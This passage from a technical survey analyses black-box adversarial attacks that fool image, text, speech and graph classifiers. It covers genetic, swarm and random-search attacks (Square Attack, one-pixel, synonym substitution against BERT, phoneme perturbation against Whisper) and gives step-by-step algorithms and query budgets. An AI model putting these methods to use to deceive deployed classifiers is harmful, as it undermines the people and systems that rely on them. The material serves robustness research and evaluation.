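| Genetic algorithm | 24.7%, 1.0 | 61.0%, 11.2 |
| Grey wolf optimizer | 1.3%, 1.0 | 32.5%, 16.4 |
| INFO | 26.0%, 1.0 | 26.0%, 1.1 |

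The text defines first success as a number of queries, but the column almost certainly counts iterations of 500 candidates, so a value of 1.0 means at least 500 queries, and perhaps 1,000 if the initial population is separate. All the optimizers start from the same kind of random noise, so their success rates would be about equal if every success had come on the first query, but the grey wolf optimizer's 1.3% is far from the others.

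Without the penalty, nearly every success came in the first iteration, before the optimizers could search. The size of the perturbations also suggests that little searching took place. Uniform random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 has a root-mean-square size of 0.058, and the genetic algorithm's successful perturbations averaged 0.057. At a bound of 0.2, the figures are 0.115 and 0.111. Noise this strong is roughly 9 to 18 times the average change that Szegedy and colleagues needed with a gradient, so some of it can be expected to change a label. On ImageNet at a bound of 0.2, six of the seven optimizers succeeded on 85% to 100% of images, again almost always in the first iteration. At a bound of 0.01, none of the seven succeeded on any image.

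The optimizers achieved surprisingly little afterwards. GenAttack reached 96.5% on CIFAR-10 in the harder targeted task, at half the bound and with a median of 804 queries, while these runs allowed about 250,000. Oddly, a penalty on perturbation size also made success more common. The paper describes the task as a minimization, yet its objective is highest when an attack succeeds with little noise. Minimizing it would strengthen the correct label and, with the penalty on, add as much noise as possible. Consistent with this, the grey wolf optimizer's successful perturbations grew from 0.034 to 0.089 with the penalty. However, the genetic algorithm's did not grow, and the results table treats higher values as better, so the mistake may be only in the wording.

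The ranking of the seven optimizers is weak evidence. The success rates are multiples of 1/77 on CIFAR-10 and 1/20 on ImageNet, which suggests samples of 77 and 20 images. Zarzecki and Arabas also left all the optimizers at their default settings.

Roith and colleagues' targeted ImageNet attacks are more direct evidence on whether global search is needed. Although CBO found the global minimum of the Rastrigin function and NES got stuck in a local one, NES failed on 1.7% of images against Inception-v3 and CBO failed on 3.5%. With a bound of 0.05 and access to scores, local steps were enough for nearly every image. CBO's wider exploration helped more clearly in one-pixel attacks, where the fitness function has little slope for a local method to follow.

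## How the choice of search space changes the attack

An attacker can describe a perturbation as a list of pixel values, a grid of tiles, a sum of waves or the position and colour of one pixel. The attacker picks a description before choosing a search algorithm, and also decides which random changes to try. On large images, these two decisions can matter more than whether the search uses a genetic algorithm, a swarm or a single candidate.

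### Why dimension hurts

Suppose the attacker tests a small step along a random unit vector u. If g is the gradient of the fitness, the fitness changes in proportion to u·g. The change is largest along g, where u·g = ‖g‖, so a random direction achieves a fraction |u·g|/‖g‖ of the largest possible change.

To find the average share, draw d independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and divide the resulting list z by its length. Every direction is then equally likely, so we can rotate the axes until the gradient lies along the first one. The share becomes |z₁|/‖z‖. The average size of z₁ is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and ‖z‖ is close to √d when d is large, so

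average share ≈ √(2/(πd)).

| Search space | Dimensions d | Average share of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.014 |
| 50 by 50 colour tiles | 7,500 | 0.0092 |
| 96 by 96 colour noise, as in GenAttack | 27,648 | 0.0048 |
| Pixel values of a 299 by 299 colour image | 268,203 | 0.0015 |

The number of queries changes by a larger factor than the shares do. Suppose the attacker takes T equal steps in perpendicular directions in a space of d dimensions, and always picks the helpful sign. The perturbation's length grows as √T and the gain in fitness as T. If the total length is fixed, the gain is proportional to √(T/d), so the number of steps needed for a given gain is proportional to d. Going from 268,203 dimensions to 27,648 would cut the number of steps by a factor of 9.7.

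These figures assume that the smaller space contains the whole gradient. If a space of m dimensions contains only a fraction κ of the gradient's length, the average share is κ√(2/(πm)), which beats searching all d pixel values only if

κ > √(m/d).

For 96 by 96 noise, the threshold for κ is 0.32. If the gradient's entries were independent random numbers, κ would also be about 0.32, and coarse noise would have no advantage. Coarse noise helps only because neighbouring entries of a real gradient tend to be similar.

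Changing pixels in groups can rule out every adversarial example if the weights within a group have opposite signs. The four-pixel classifier from the GenAttack example has weights w = (4, −2, 1, −3), and the attack succeeds if w·δ exceeds 0.6. With a bound of 0.1 on each pixel's change, the best perturbation reaches 1.0. If the attacker must change the first two pixels together and the last two together, the best perturbation is (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1), which reaches only 0.4, so the attack fails. With weights of (4, 3, −2, −1), the same perturbation would reach 1.0, and the attacker would have two numbers to find instead of four.

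### Tiles

Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*, divided the image into equal square tiles and gave every pixel in a tile the same change, relying on an earlier observation that the gradient's values at nearby pixels are correlated. They ran several evolution strategies on the tiles. The single-candidate strategy keeps one perturbation and changes it by random amounts drawn from a Cauchy distribution, so the changes vary widely in size. The results below are for untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries.

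| Optimizer | Tiles per side | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single candidate | 30 | 95.2% | 466 | 60 |
| Single candidate | 50 | 97.3% | 510 | 63 |
| Full CMA-ES | 30 | 98.9% | 589 | 232 |
| Full CMA-ES | 50 | 99.2% | 630 | 259 |

With either optimizer, the attack succeeded on more images when it used the finer grid, but it needed more queries. The finer grid can represent adversarial examples that the coarser one cannot, but it has more dimensions to search.

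The values allowed in each tile also matter. Meunier and colleagues tried two encodings. In the continuous one, the change is ε·tanh(τ), where τ can be any number, so the change stays within the bound. In the discrete one, each change is either +ε or −ε, and the optimizer adjusts the probability of each. Successful perturbations often lie at these extremes, so the discrete encoding skips many poor candidates. With diagonal CMA-ES and 50 tiles per side, it cut the median number of queries for untargeted attacks from 191 to 38. In targeted attacks with the same optimizer, however, it lowered the success rate from 94.0% to 64.2%.

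Tiles also make random noise more effective. Meunier and colleagues drew a single tiled perturbation at random and found that at ε = 0.05 it fooled networks surprisingly often. They acknowledge that this partly explains their attack's low query counts, since an evolution strategy's first queries are close to random guesses. The same number of tiles worked best for all three networks and every noise strength they tried.

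### Low frequencies

Another way to make neighbouring pixels change together is to build the perturbation from smooth waves. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, describes an image as a sum of patterns. Along one side of an image N pixels wide, pattern j has the value

cos((i + ½)·j·π/N)

at pixel i. Small values of j give slow changes across the image, while large values give fine detail. *QEBA* (2020), a label-only attack, searches only the low frequencies on the grounds that they hold most of the gradient's information.

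Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested waves against pixels using the same very simple algorithm, SimBA. It starts with a set of perpendicular directions of length 1 and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a direction q that it has not used before.
2. Add εq to the image, where ε is here a step size, and query the classifier. If the probability of the correct label falls, keep the change.
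3. Otherwise subtract εq instead, and keep that change if the probability falls.

Because the directions are perpendicular, T accepted steps give a perturbation with an L2 length of √T·ε before any clipping. With a step size ε of 0.2, a hundred accepted steps give a length of 2.

In the pixel version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. The wave version starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds higher ones if it uses those up. On a test image, either adding or subtracting the direction lowered the correct label's probability for 98% of the low-frequency directions, but for only 73% of the pixel directions. If the probability changed linearly, one of the two signs would almost always help, so the failures suggest that a single pixel's effect is often too irregular for its slope to predict well.

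The table shows the results on ResNet-50.

| Directions | Untargeted: success, average, median queries | Targeted: success, average, median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 98.6%, 1,665, 944 | 100%, 7,899, 7,038 |
| Low frequencies | 97.8%, 1,283, 582 | 96.5%, 8,824, 4,854 |

Low frequencies cut the median by 38% in untargeted attacks and 31% in targeted ones. But for some images, the wave version found no adversarial example even after 60,000 queries, presumably because κ was too small. On CIFAR-10, where images have only 3,072 values, the wave version had no advantage. Targeted attacks took an average of 353 queries with waves and 322 with pixels.

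### The inputs of an image generator

A generative model can shrink the search space much further. The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a short list of random numbers, a point in its latent space, into a realistic image. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm to search the latent space, with generators that take 100 numbers for handwritten digits and 80 for CIFAR-10. In 80 dimensions, a random direction captures about 9% of the gradient, six times as much as in CIFAR-10 pixel space.

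The attacker asks the generator for an image of a chosen class k and looks for inputs that produce images the classifier gets wrong. The algorithm selects parents by tournaments of three, swaps a stretch of numbers between them and adds Gaussian noise. The more successful of the two fitness functions on digits was

Φ = 1 − (p₁ − p₂) + 1 − p_k,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities. It rewards images that leave the classifier undecided and that it does not assign to class k.

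Nesmachnow and Toutouh report success rates of up to 35% on digits and 75% on CIFAR-10. These rates can't be compared with GenAttack's, because the digits figure is the share of all 1.5 million images generated during the search that counted as attacks, while GenAttack's is the share of given photographs that it successfully attacked. Nesmachnow and Toutouh also count an image as an attack if the classifier's top two probabilities are nearly equal.

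Latent-space search has no original image and so no bound ε. The only evidence that an image shows a 4 is that the attacker set the generator to produce a 4. If the generator draws something that looks like a 9, "9" is the correct label, but the fitness function still gives the image a better score for it. Nesmachnow and Toutouh require that people still recognize the intended class, but neither fitness function measures this. Latent-space search is therefore better suited to finding unusual images that confuse a classifier than to altering a particular photograph.

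### One pixel

The smallest search space needs only five numbers. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed a single pixel, described by its two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. The pixel can take any colour, so the attack limits L0 to one pixel but does not limit L∞.

They searched with differential evolution. For each candidate i, the algorithm picks three others at random and computes

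child = x_r1 + F·(x_r2 − x_r3),

with F = 0.5. The child replaces candidate i if it is fitter. Because each child competes only with one candidate, a good solution can't quickly take over the population. The population also sets the size of its own changes. They are large while the candidates are scattered and shrink as the candidates gather.

Take three candidates on a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide.

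| | x | y | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_r1 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 30 | 90 |
| x_r2 | 14 | 12 | 250 | 10 | 60 |
| x_r3 | 8 | 16 | 150 | 50 | 80 |
| Child | 13 | 18 | 250 | 10 | 80 |

Su and colleagues print the formula with a plus sign between x_r2 and x_r3, which is almost certainly a misprint. The plus sign would put this child at y = 34, outside the image, with a red value of 400, above the maximum of 255. On average, it would double every number in each generation.

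The search used a population of 400 and ran for up to 100 generations. Su and colleagues first attacked a version of CIFAR-10 from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, which includes blurred, rotated and otherwise altered images. They then ran a smaller search on the original test images, using only those that the networks classified correctly. All the figures are untargeted success rates.

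| Network | Kaggle images | Kaggle images, random search | Original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

The last column better shows how often changing one pixel is enough on a clean image. The attack succeeded on 16% of 150 ImageNet images against AlexNet, an early network.

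Differential evolution beat random search on all three networks, by the widest margin on VGG16. It is unclear how much of this advantage came from evolution, because Su and colleagues describe the random search as 100 attempts per image but also write that both methods used the same number of evaluations.

The one-pixel attack also shows that a search in few dimensions is not necessarily easy. A random direction in five dimensions captures over a third of the gradient, but the gradient is of little use here. Moving the changed pixel one place to the left can alter the classifier's output unpredictably, so knowing a good position does little to help find a better one. Roith and colleagues point out that the space is small enough to search in other ways. If the attacker allows only the eight most extreme colours, trying each one at every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries.

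### Random squares

The Square Attack goes the other way. It can change every pixel value of the image, so it doesn't reduce the number of dimensions, but it makes only changes that are likely to affect a neural network. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, combined this idea with random search, one of the simplest optimization methods. The L∞ version works as follows:

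1. Start from the vertical stripes that QuEry Attack later borrowed.
2. Choose a square at a random position. In each colour channel, set the perturbation inside the square to +ε or −ε at random.
3. Query the classifier and keep the square if it reduces the margin between the correct label and its closest rival.
4. Repeat with smaller squares as the search goes on.

Each square initially covers 5% of the image, and this area halves eight times over 10,000 queries. On a 299 by 299 image, the side shrinks from 67 pixels to 4. Except in pixels that are nearly black or white, every value stays exactly ε from the original, so the attack uses the whole bound from its first query.

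The argument for square perturbations starts from the first layer of a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image. A filter can respond most strongly when the perturbation covers its whole window. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square, or the shape closest to one, contains the most filter windows. With 36 pixels and a 3 by 3 filter, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 windows, a 3 by 12 rectangle contains 10, and a 2 by 18 strip contains none. The argument covers only the first layer and only the largest possible response, so it motivates the choice of squares more than it explains why they work.

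The experiment on ResNet-50 is stronger evidence because it used the same algorithm throughout and varied only the shape and signs of each update or the starting noise. With a bound of 0.05, every version succeeded on all the images.

| Changed pixels | Signs within each colour channel | Starting noise | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
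| Scattered | The same | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | The same | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | The same | Random pixels | 91 | 26 |
| Square | The same | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Gathering the changed pixels into a square and giving them the same sign cut the average number of queries from 401 to 73. Andriushchenko and colleagues have a convergence guarantee for squares with independent signs, but not for the faster single-sign version. If the gradient alternated between positive and negative in a chessboard pattern, its effects would nearly cancel inside a single-sign square. The success of the single-sign version is therefore further evidence that the gradients of these networks do not alternate this way.

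An L2 bound limits the total length of the perturbation, so changing one part of the image leaves less length for the others. The L2 version of the Square Attack therefore erases the perturbation in one square and uses the freed length to change another. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared it with the low-frequency version of SimBA at an L2 bound of 5. On Inception-v3, the Square Attack failed on 7.1% of images and SimBA on 35.5%. On ResNet-50, the failure rates were 0.7% and 12.7%. Both attacks keep a single candidate, but SimBA never reuses a direction, so it cannot undo a bad step.

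The drawback of the Square Attack is visible noise. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) compared it with a method that estimates a smoothed gradient from ten samples at a time. The Square Attack succeeded on all 100 images from each of three datasets. The gradient-estimating method succeeded less often on ImageNet but produced much smaller perturbations on all three datasets.

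### Squares as coordinates and squares as moves

Squares may help because they describe perturbations well or because they are good changes to try. Roith and colleagues tested both possibilities with consensus-based optimization (CBO), the swarm method in which particles move towards a weighted average.

In the first version, a particle holds the positions and sizes of 50 squares, which takes only 150 numbers. In the second, a particle is a full-size perturbation, and the random noise added to it at each step is a square, drawn as in the Square Attack. The table gives failure rates for untargeted attacks on ImageNet with a bound of 0.05.

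| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, 50 encoded squares | 29.6% | 17.2% | 14.9% |
| CBO, 50 encoded squares | 20.9% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| CBO, squares as random moves | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Square Attack, single candidate | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On Inception-v3, replacing NES with CBO reduced the failure rate by 8.7 percentage points, while changing how CBO used squares reduced it by 19.7. The better version of CBO had far more dimensions, so the number of dimensions cannot explain the difference. The lower-dimensional encoding is restrictive because it fixes the colour shift of each square at random before the search starts. If a shift has the wrong sign, the optimizer can only move or shrink the square. The Square Attack draws new signs with every square and can place thousands of squares.

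The comparison is not perfectly controlled. For the second version, Roith and colleagues also cut the swarm from 50 particles to 10 and gave the fittest particles more weight. They took the Square Attack's results from the attack's original paper, so the images may differ. But these differences are unlikely to explain a drop from 20.9% to 1.2%.

They saw a similar effect with low frequencies. On Inception-v3 with an L2 bound of 3, CBO succeeded on 19.6% of images when its noise changed all 2,352 wave coefficients, and on 59.1% when each random move changed a single wave. NES did better than both, at 68.7%. SimBA reached 86.9% when they ran its code, but its perturbations had an average length of 4.6, well above the limit for the other attacks. They were puzzled that this fell short of the 97.8% that Guo and colleagues had published. The gap is probably because Guo and colleagues tested ResNet-50,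 which is easier to attack.

Dong and colleagues describe designing mutation and recombination to fit the representation as a general feature of evolutionary computation. In these experiments, matching these operators to the representation helped more than using a population.

### What can be said for populations

If a single candidate does as well as a swarm once both use squares, the swarm may be redundant. Roith and colleagues considered this possibility by varying how strongly CBO's particles move towards their weighted average, in 50 attacks on Inception-v3 that used squares as moves. On average, the attacks needed fewer queries when the particles interacted.

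This test is weaker support for populations than it seems, because it compares a swarm that uses fitness with one that ignores it. In CBO, fitness affects the particles only through the weighted average, so with the interaction switched off, each particle keeps every random square it adds, even the bad ones. A fairer test would compare the swarm with ten separate copies of the Square Attack, or with one copy allowed ten times as many queries.

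One-pixel attacks make a better case. Roith and colleagues ran several optimizers on the five-number space, using 1,000 ImageNet images, and the table gives the untargeted success rates.

| Optimizer | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 7.1% | 11.1% | 15.4% |
| CBO | 7.5% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Single candidate, Cauchy steps | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| NES | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |

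Differential evolution and CBO, the two methods that keep their populations spread out, did best on every network. Differential evolution is the older method, but it did as well as CBO. Having candidates in many parts of the image helps because there is little structure to guide a local search.

The two weaker methods had handicaps, however. NES used noise with a width of 0.001 on coordinates scaled from 0 to 1, where a pixel of a 224 by 224 image is about 0.0045 wide. Most of its samples therefore landed on the same pixel and gave no information about where to move. The single-candidate strategy, as Meunier and colleagues describe it, shrinks its typical step by 16% after every failure. After 32 failures in a row, the step is 1/256 of its original size, or roughly one pixel. Its successes came early, at a median of 28 queries on Inception-v3, which suggests it often stopped exploring too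 soon. A single candidate with steps of fixed size, or one that restarted when it got stuck, might do better.

### Do squares work on transformers?

All the networks in these comparisons are convolutional, and the argument for squares depends on their sliding filters. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into a fixed grid of patches and processes them as a sequence. The patches don't overlap as filter windows do, so a square doesn't gain coverage from overlap. In ViT-B/16, a common model, each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, so a square less than 16 pixels wide can't fully cover even one.

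*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) compared the Square Attack with a new attack inspired by reinforcement learning. Against Inception-v3, the Square Attack needed fewer queries on most images, but the new attack did better on the difficult ones. Against ViT-B/16, the new attack had a significantly lower median query count. The paper concludes that the Square Attack's striped starting noise, which suits convolutional networks, does not work well on transformers.

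That explanation fits the ResNet-50 experiment, where replacing the stripes with random pixels more than doubled the median but raised the average by only a quarter. However, the squares could also cause a higher median, so this comparison does not show whether squares suit transformers.

Squares might still work reasonably well on a transformer, because the first ones are large. On a 224 by 224 image, they are 50 pixels wide, so each covers at least four whole patches and shifts each colour channel of a patch in one direction. Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the shape of the updates on ResNet-50, and a similar test on a transformer would show whether squares are still the best choice.

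Label-only attacks show a clearer difference. In *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024), transformers resisted attacks designed for convolutional networks better than ResNet-50 and VGG16 did. Attacks adapted to transformers did much better, and the paper concludes that transformers are not always more robust than convolutional networks. A network may therefore resist an attack only because of the space the attack searches.

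## Evolutionary attacks on text, audio and graphs

An attacker can raise a pixel value by 0.01 and still have an image, but can't change a word by such a small amount. A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a white-box attacker can use the gradient to compute which way to move that list. The resulting list almost never matches a real word, so the attacker has to jump to a nearby word instead. The gradient may not accurately predict the effect of that jump, because it describes only very small steps.

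Population search avoids this problem because it only swaps and recombines whole words. If the attacker lists acceptable substitutes for each word, any combination of them is a candidate, and crossover between two candidates always gives another. A ten-word sentence with four substitutes per word has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, versions. That is too many to try, but the search only has to score the versions it visits.

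### The genetic attack on text

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, built a genetic attack on text classifiers in the same year as GenAttack. Like GenAttack, it is score-based and targeted. The mutation step, which they call Perturb, works as follows:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions.
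2. Find its eight nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Drop any neighbour that is more than 0.5 away.
3. Score how well each neighbour fits the surrounding words, using a language model, and keep the best four.
4. Query the classifier with each of the four and keep the one that gives the target label the highest probability.

Perturb tests several changes and keeps the best, whereas GenAttack mutates at random. The first generation is 60 versions of the text, each with one word changed. The attack then breeds new versions much as GenAttack does, taking each word from either parent with equal chance and applying Perturb to the child. Each mutation takes up to four queries, so a full run of 20 generations takes about 4,700 queries.

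Here is an invented review that a classifier correctly labels negative. The attacker wants the label "positive".

| Stage | Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | I found the plot dull, the jokes stale and the ending forced, despite a good cast. | 0.10 |
| First generation, parent A | I found the plot *dreary*, the jokes stale and the ending forced, despite a good cast. | 0.24 |
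| First generation, parent B | I found the plot dull, the jokes stale and the *finale* forced, despite a good cast. | 0.18 |
| Second generation, after crossover | I found the plot *dreary*, the jokes stale and the *finale* forced, despite a good cast. | 0.37 |
| Second generation, after Perturb | I found the plot *dreary*, the jokes *old* and the *finale* forced, despite a good cast. | 0.56 |

A child of A and B has a one in four chance of inheriting both changes. The final version changes 3 of the 16 words, or 19%, just under the 20% limit that Alzantot and colleagues set for film reviews.

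They attacked two classifiers. One was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, trained to judge whether IMDB film reviews are positive or negative. The attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Applying Perturb greedily, without a population, succeeded on 52% and changed 19% of the words.

The other classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The attacker could change only the second sentence, and at most a quarter of its words. The attack succeeded on 70% of 500 examples, changing 23% of the words, while the greedy version never succeeded. These sentences average nine words, so the limit usually allows two changes. With four substitutes per word, there are only about 600 ways to change one or two words out of nine. An attacker could try them all with far fewer queries than a full run of the genetic algorithm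 needs.

### A swarm of sentences

Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, adapted the particle swarm to text. A particle's position is now a sentence. Its velocity has one number v for each word, which sets the probability of adopting the corresponding word from a better sentence:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)).

The attack updates each velocity by

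v ← ωv + (1 − ω)·[I(own best) + I(swarm's best)],

where ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the run. Zang and colleagues print I as +1 if the particle already has the same word as that best sentence, and −1 if it has a different one. That makes a particle less likely to adopt a word precisely when it differs from its own, so the signs are almost certainly the wrong way round.

Suppose a particle has the word "stale", while its own best sentence and the swarm's best both have "old". If v is 0.5 and ω is 0.8, the corrected rule gives a new velocity of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 and a probability of 69%. The printed rule gives a probability of 50%.

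Before any words change, the algorithm chooses at random whether to move the particle towards its own best, and then whether to move it towards the swarm's best. The chance of the first move falls from 80% to 20% during the search, while the chance of the second rises from 20% to 80%, so the particles explore separately at first and gather later. In the example, the particle would have about a 61% chance of adopting "old" in the first iteration. A mutation may then replace one word at random, and is less likely the further the sentence has moved from the original.

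Zang and colleagues also took substitutes from a different source, HowNet, a dictionary that labels each sense of a word with basic units of meaning called sememes. Two words can replace each other if they are the same part of speech and have a sense with identical labels. This gave 11 to 14 substitutes per word, compared with three or four from the genetic attack's embeddings and from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words into synonyms.

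The table shows success rates against BERT, a 2018 language model that they trained as a classifier. SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, and SNLI contains sentence pairs like those in the earlier test.

| Substitutes and search | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, genetic | 87.5% | 66.2% | 44.3% |
| WordNet, genetic | 92.9% | 78.4% | 56.0% |
| WordNet, swarm | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |
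| HowNet, swarm | 98.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |

On SST-2, the full swarm attack beat the original genetic attack by 25 percentage points, but only 2.5 of these came from replacing the genetic algorithm with a swarm while keeping the same synonyms. As with images, the choice of search space mattered more than the algorithm. (The paper's results for the other two pairings, embeddings with a swarm and HowNet with a genetic algorithm, are identical in all six tests, so at least one set must be a copying error.)

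The swarm attack also changed fewer words than the original genetic attack. On BERT, it changed 3.7% of the words in IMDB reviews compared with 7.4% for the genetic attack, 8.2% compared with 10.4% in SST-2, and 11.7% compared with 13.0% in SNLI.

### Do the substitutes keep the meaning?

A changed review is an adversarial example only if its correct label stays the same. Changing a pixel by 0.01 rarely affects the correct label of an image, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. HowNet's substitutes for "pie" include "cheese", "ham" and "popcorn", which are not synonyms of "pie", although using them may not change the reviewer's opinion.

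Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 of their altered reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. The volunteers also rated how similar the altered reviews were to the originals, giving an average of 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Alzantot and colleagues call this difference small, although it is close to the middle of the scale.

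Zang and colleagues found a bigger problem in the shorter SST-2 sentences. Paid annotators agreed with the original label for 90% of unaltered sentences, but for only 72% of those the swarm attack had altered to fool BERT and 74.5% of those the genetic attack had altered. The difference between the two attacks was not statistically significant. Multiplying each attack's success rate by its rate of label agreement gives an adjusted success rate of about 66% for the swarm attack and 49% for the genetic attack. When Zang and colleagues loosened the genetic attack's limits on substitutes, its success rate against BERT rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but its adjusted rate fell from 49% to 47%. Against an LSTM classifier, the adjusted rate rose from 44% to 54%.

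In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) applied a stricter test, whether the changes preserved the passage's meaning. They argue that people may call two texts "similar" just because most of the words match. When people rated their agreement that the meaning was preserved, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the genetic attack's reviews averaged 2.70. In 32% of them, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original. TextFooler, a greedy attack that replaces the most important words first, scored 3.28 for meaning but added errors to half of its texts.

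Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits until judges on average agreed or very nearly agreed that the meaning was preserved. Its success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 86.6% to 10.6% on another set of film reviews. Most of the earlier successes therefore depended on the looser limits.

They also compared the two search methods under identical limits. The genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often, on 95.0% of texts compared with 91.1% under the loose limits and on 12.0% compared with 10.6% under the strict ones. But it used an average of 3,226 queries instead of 77 under the loose limits, and 4,432 instead of 27 under the strict ones.

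The substitutes often go wrong because few of a word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space are synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the 30 nearest neighbours of words in the kind of embedding space that the genetic attack uses. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, about one was a synonym in a different sense, and 27 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the same word. The genetic attack considers only the eight nearest neighbours, but these can't include more true synonyms than the full 30.

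Automatic filters miss many bad substitutes. Chiang and Lee found that a widely used measure of sentence similarity scored antonyms about as highly as synonyms. When they put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each correct sentence, the grammar checker that Morris and colleagues used reported only 0.97 errors. Even the examples that passed the stricter limits often contained wrong verb forms.

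This objection has reasonable replies. Chiang and Lee accept only synonyms listed in WordNet, which has none for "pie", so some of the 27 other words may be acceptable. An attacker who wants a negative review to pass as positive also doesn't need to preserve its exact meaning, as long as readers still see that it is negative. By that standard, the swarm attack's adjusted rate of 66% is still high. Morris and colleagues accept that the right limits depend on the attacker's purpose, and some attackers can tolerate clumsy prose. Chiang and Lee recommend checking the sense of each word and testing both substitutes and filters with people or controlled experiments.

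The classifiers in these tests were LSTMs, BERT and a small sentence-pair network, so the success rates are not estimates for current large language models used as classifiers. Dong and colleagues describe research that also applies evolutionary search to prompts for language models.

### Speech that a recognizer mishears

An attacker can change the numbers in a sound recording in small steps, like the pixel values in an image. But speech is also a sequence of distinct sounds, called phonemes, and searching over these can work better. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) does this with GATAS, an attack on Whisper tiny, a small speech-recognition model. The attacker sees only the final transcript and tries to cause any error in it.

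GATAS starts from a written sentence and a text-to-speech model, which represents each phoneme as a list of 512 numbers, h. The attack mixes this list with random noise of similar size:

h′ = (1 − κ)·h + κ·noise,

where κ is between 0 and 1. The algorithm searches over only one κ per phoneme, and the text-to-speech model turns the result into sound.

The goals of the search are to remove as many of the original content words from the transcript as possible and to keep the sound close to the unaltered version. The search keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on both goals. The share of surviving words can be used to rank candidates even though a transcript gives no probabilities. The population is 100, and the search stops after 100 generations, or earlier if at least half of the content words are gone and the sound quality is high enough.

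GATAS changed the transcript for 98% of 100 sentences, using 5,067 queries on average. The same search applied directly to the sound wave succeeded on 99%, with 7,039 queries, but the recordings sounded much worse. Ten listeners rated sound quality at 4.81 out of 5 for GATAS, 1.24 for the sound-wave version and 4.92 for unaltered speech.

The success rate is generous because any change in the transcript counts, even "Heiks" for "hikes". As with synonyms, the attack may also change the correct answer. Whisper transcribed one altered recording of "A pound of sugar" as "A town of Shubber", but if the altered phonemes sounded like "town", the recognizer was right about that word. The listeners rated clarity and coherence but did not write down what they heard, so their ratings can't rule out that possibility.

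Getting a particular wrong transcript is much harder. In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018) chose two random words as the target for each of 100 recordings. They ran a genetic algorithm against DeepSpeech, an open-source recognizer, and switched to gradient estimation once the transcript was within two characters of the target. Even with access to the model's scores, they matched the target exactly for only 35% of the recordings within 3,000 generations.

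### EvA: rewiring a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as scientific papers joined by citations. A graph neural network classifies each node from its own features and those of its neighbours, so an attacker can cause errors by adding or removing links. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) used a genetic algorithm to choose which links to change.

Each candidate is a list of links to flip. Flipping adds a missing link or removes an existing one, and the length of the list is the attacker's budget. CoraML, a citation network of 2,810 papers, has 7,981 links but nearly four million possible ones, so a short list takes far less memory than a table of every pair. Crossover joins segments of two parents' lists. Mutation replaces a link with one that touches a target node the classifier still labels correctly, so that changes aren't used on nodes that are already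 misclassified.

The main comparison is with PRBCD, a leading white-box attack. PRBCD treats each link as a number between 0 and 1, follows the gradient, and then converts the result back into whole links. The table gives a standard graph network's accuracy on CoraML after each attack, compared with 81.1% before. The budget is a share of the links connected to the attacked nodes.

| Budget | Accuracy after EvA | Accuracy after PRBCD |
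|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| 5% | 53.0% | 66.5% |
| 10% | 42.0% | 58.5% |
| 20% | 35.4% | 47.2% |

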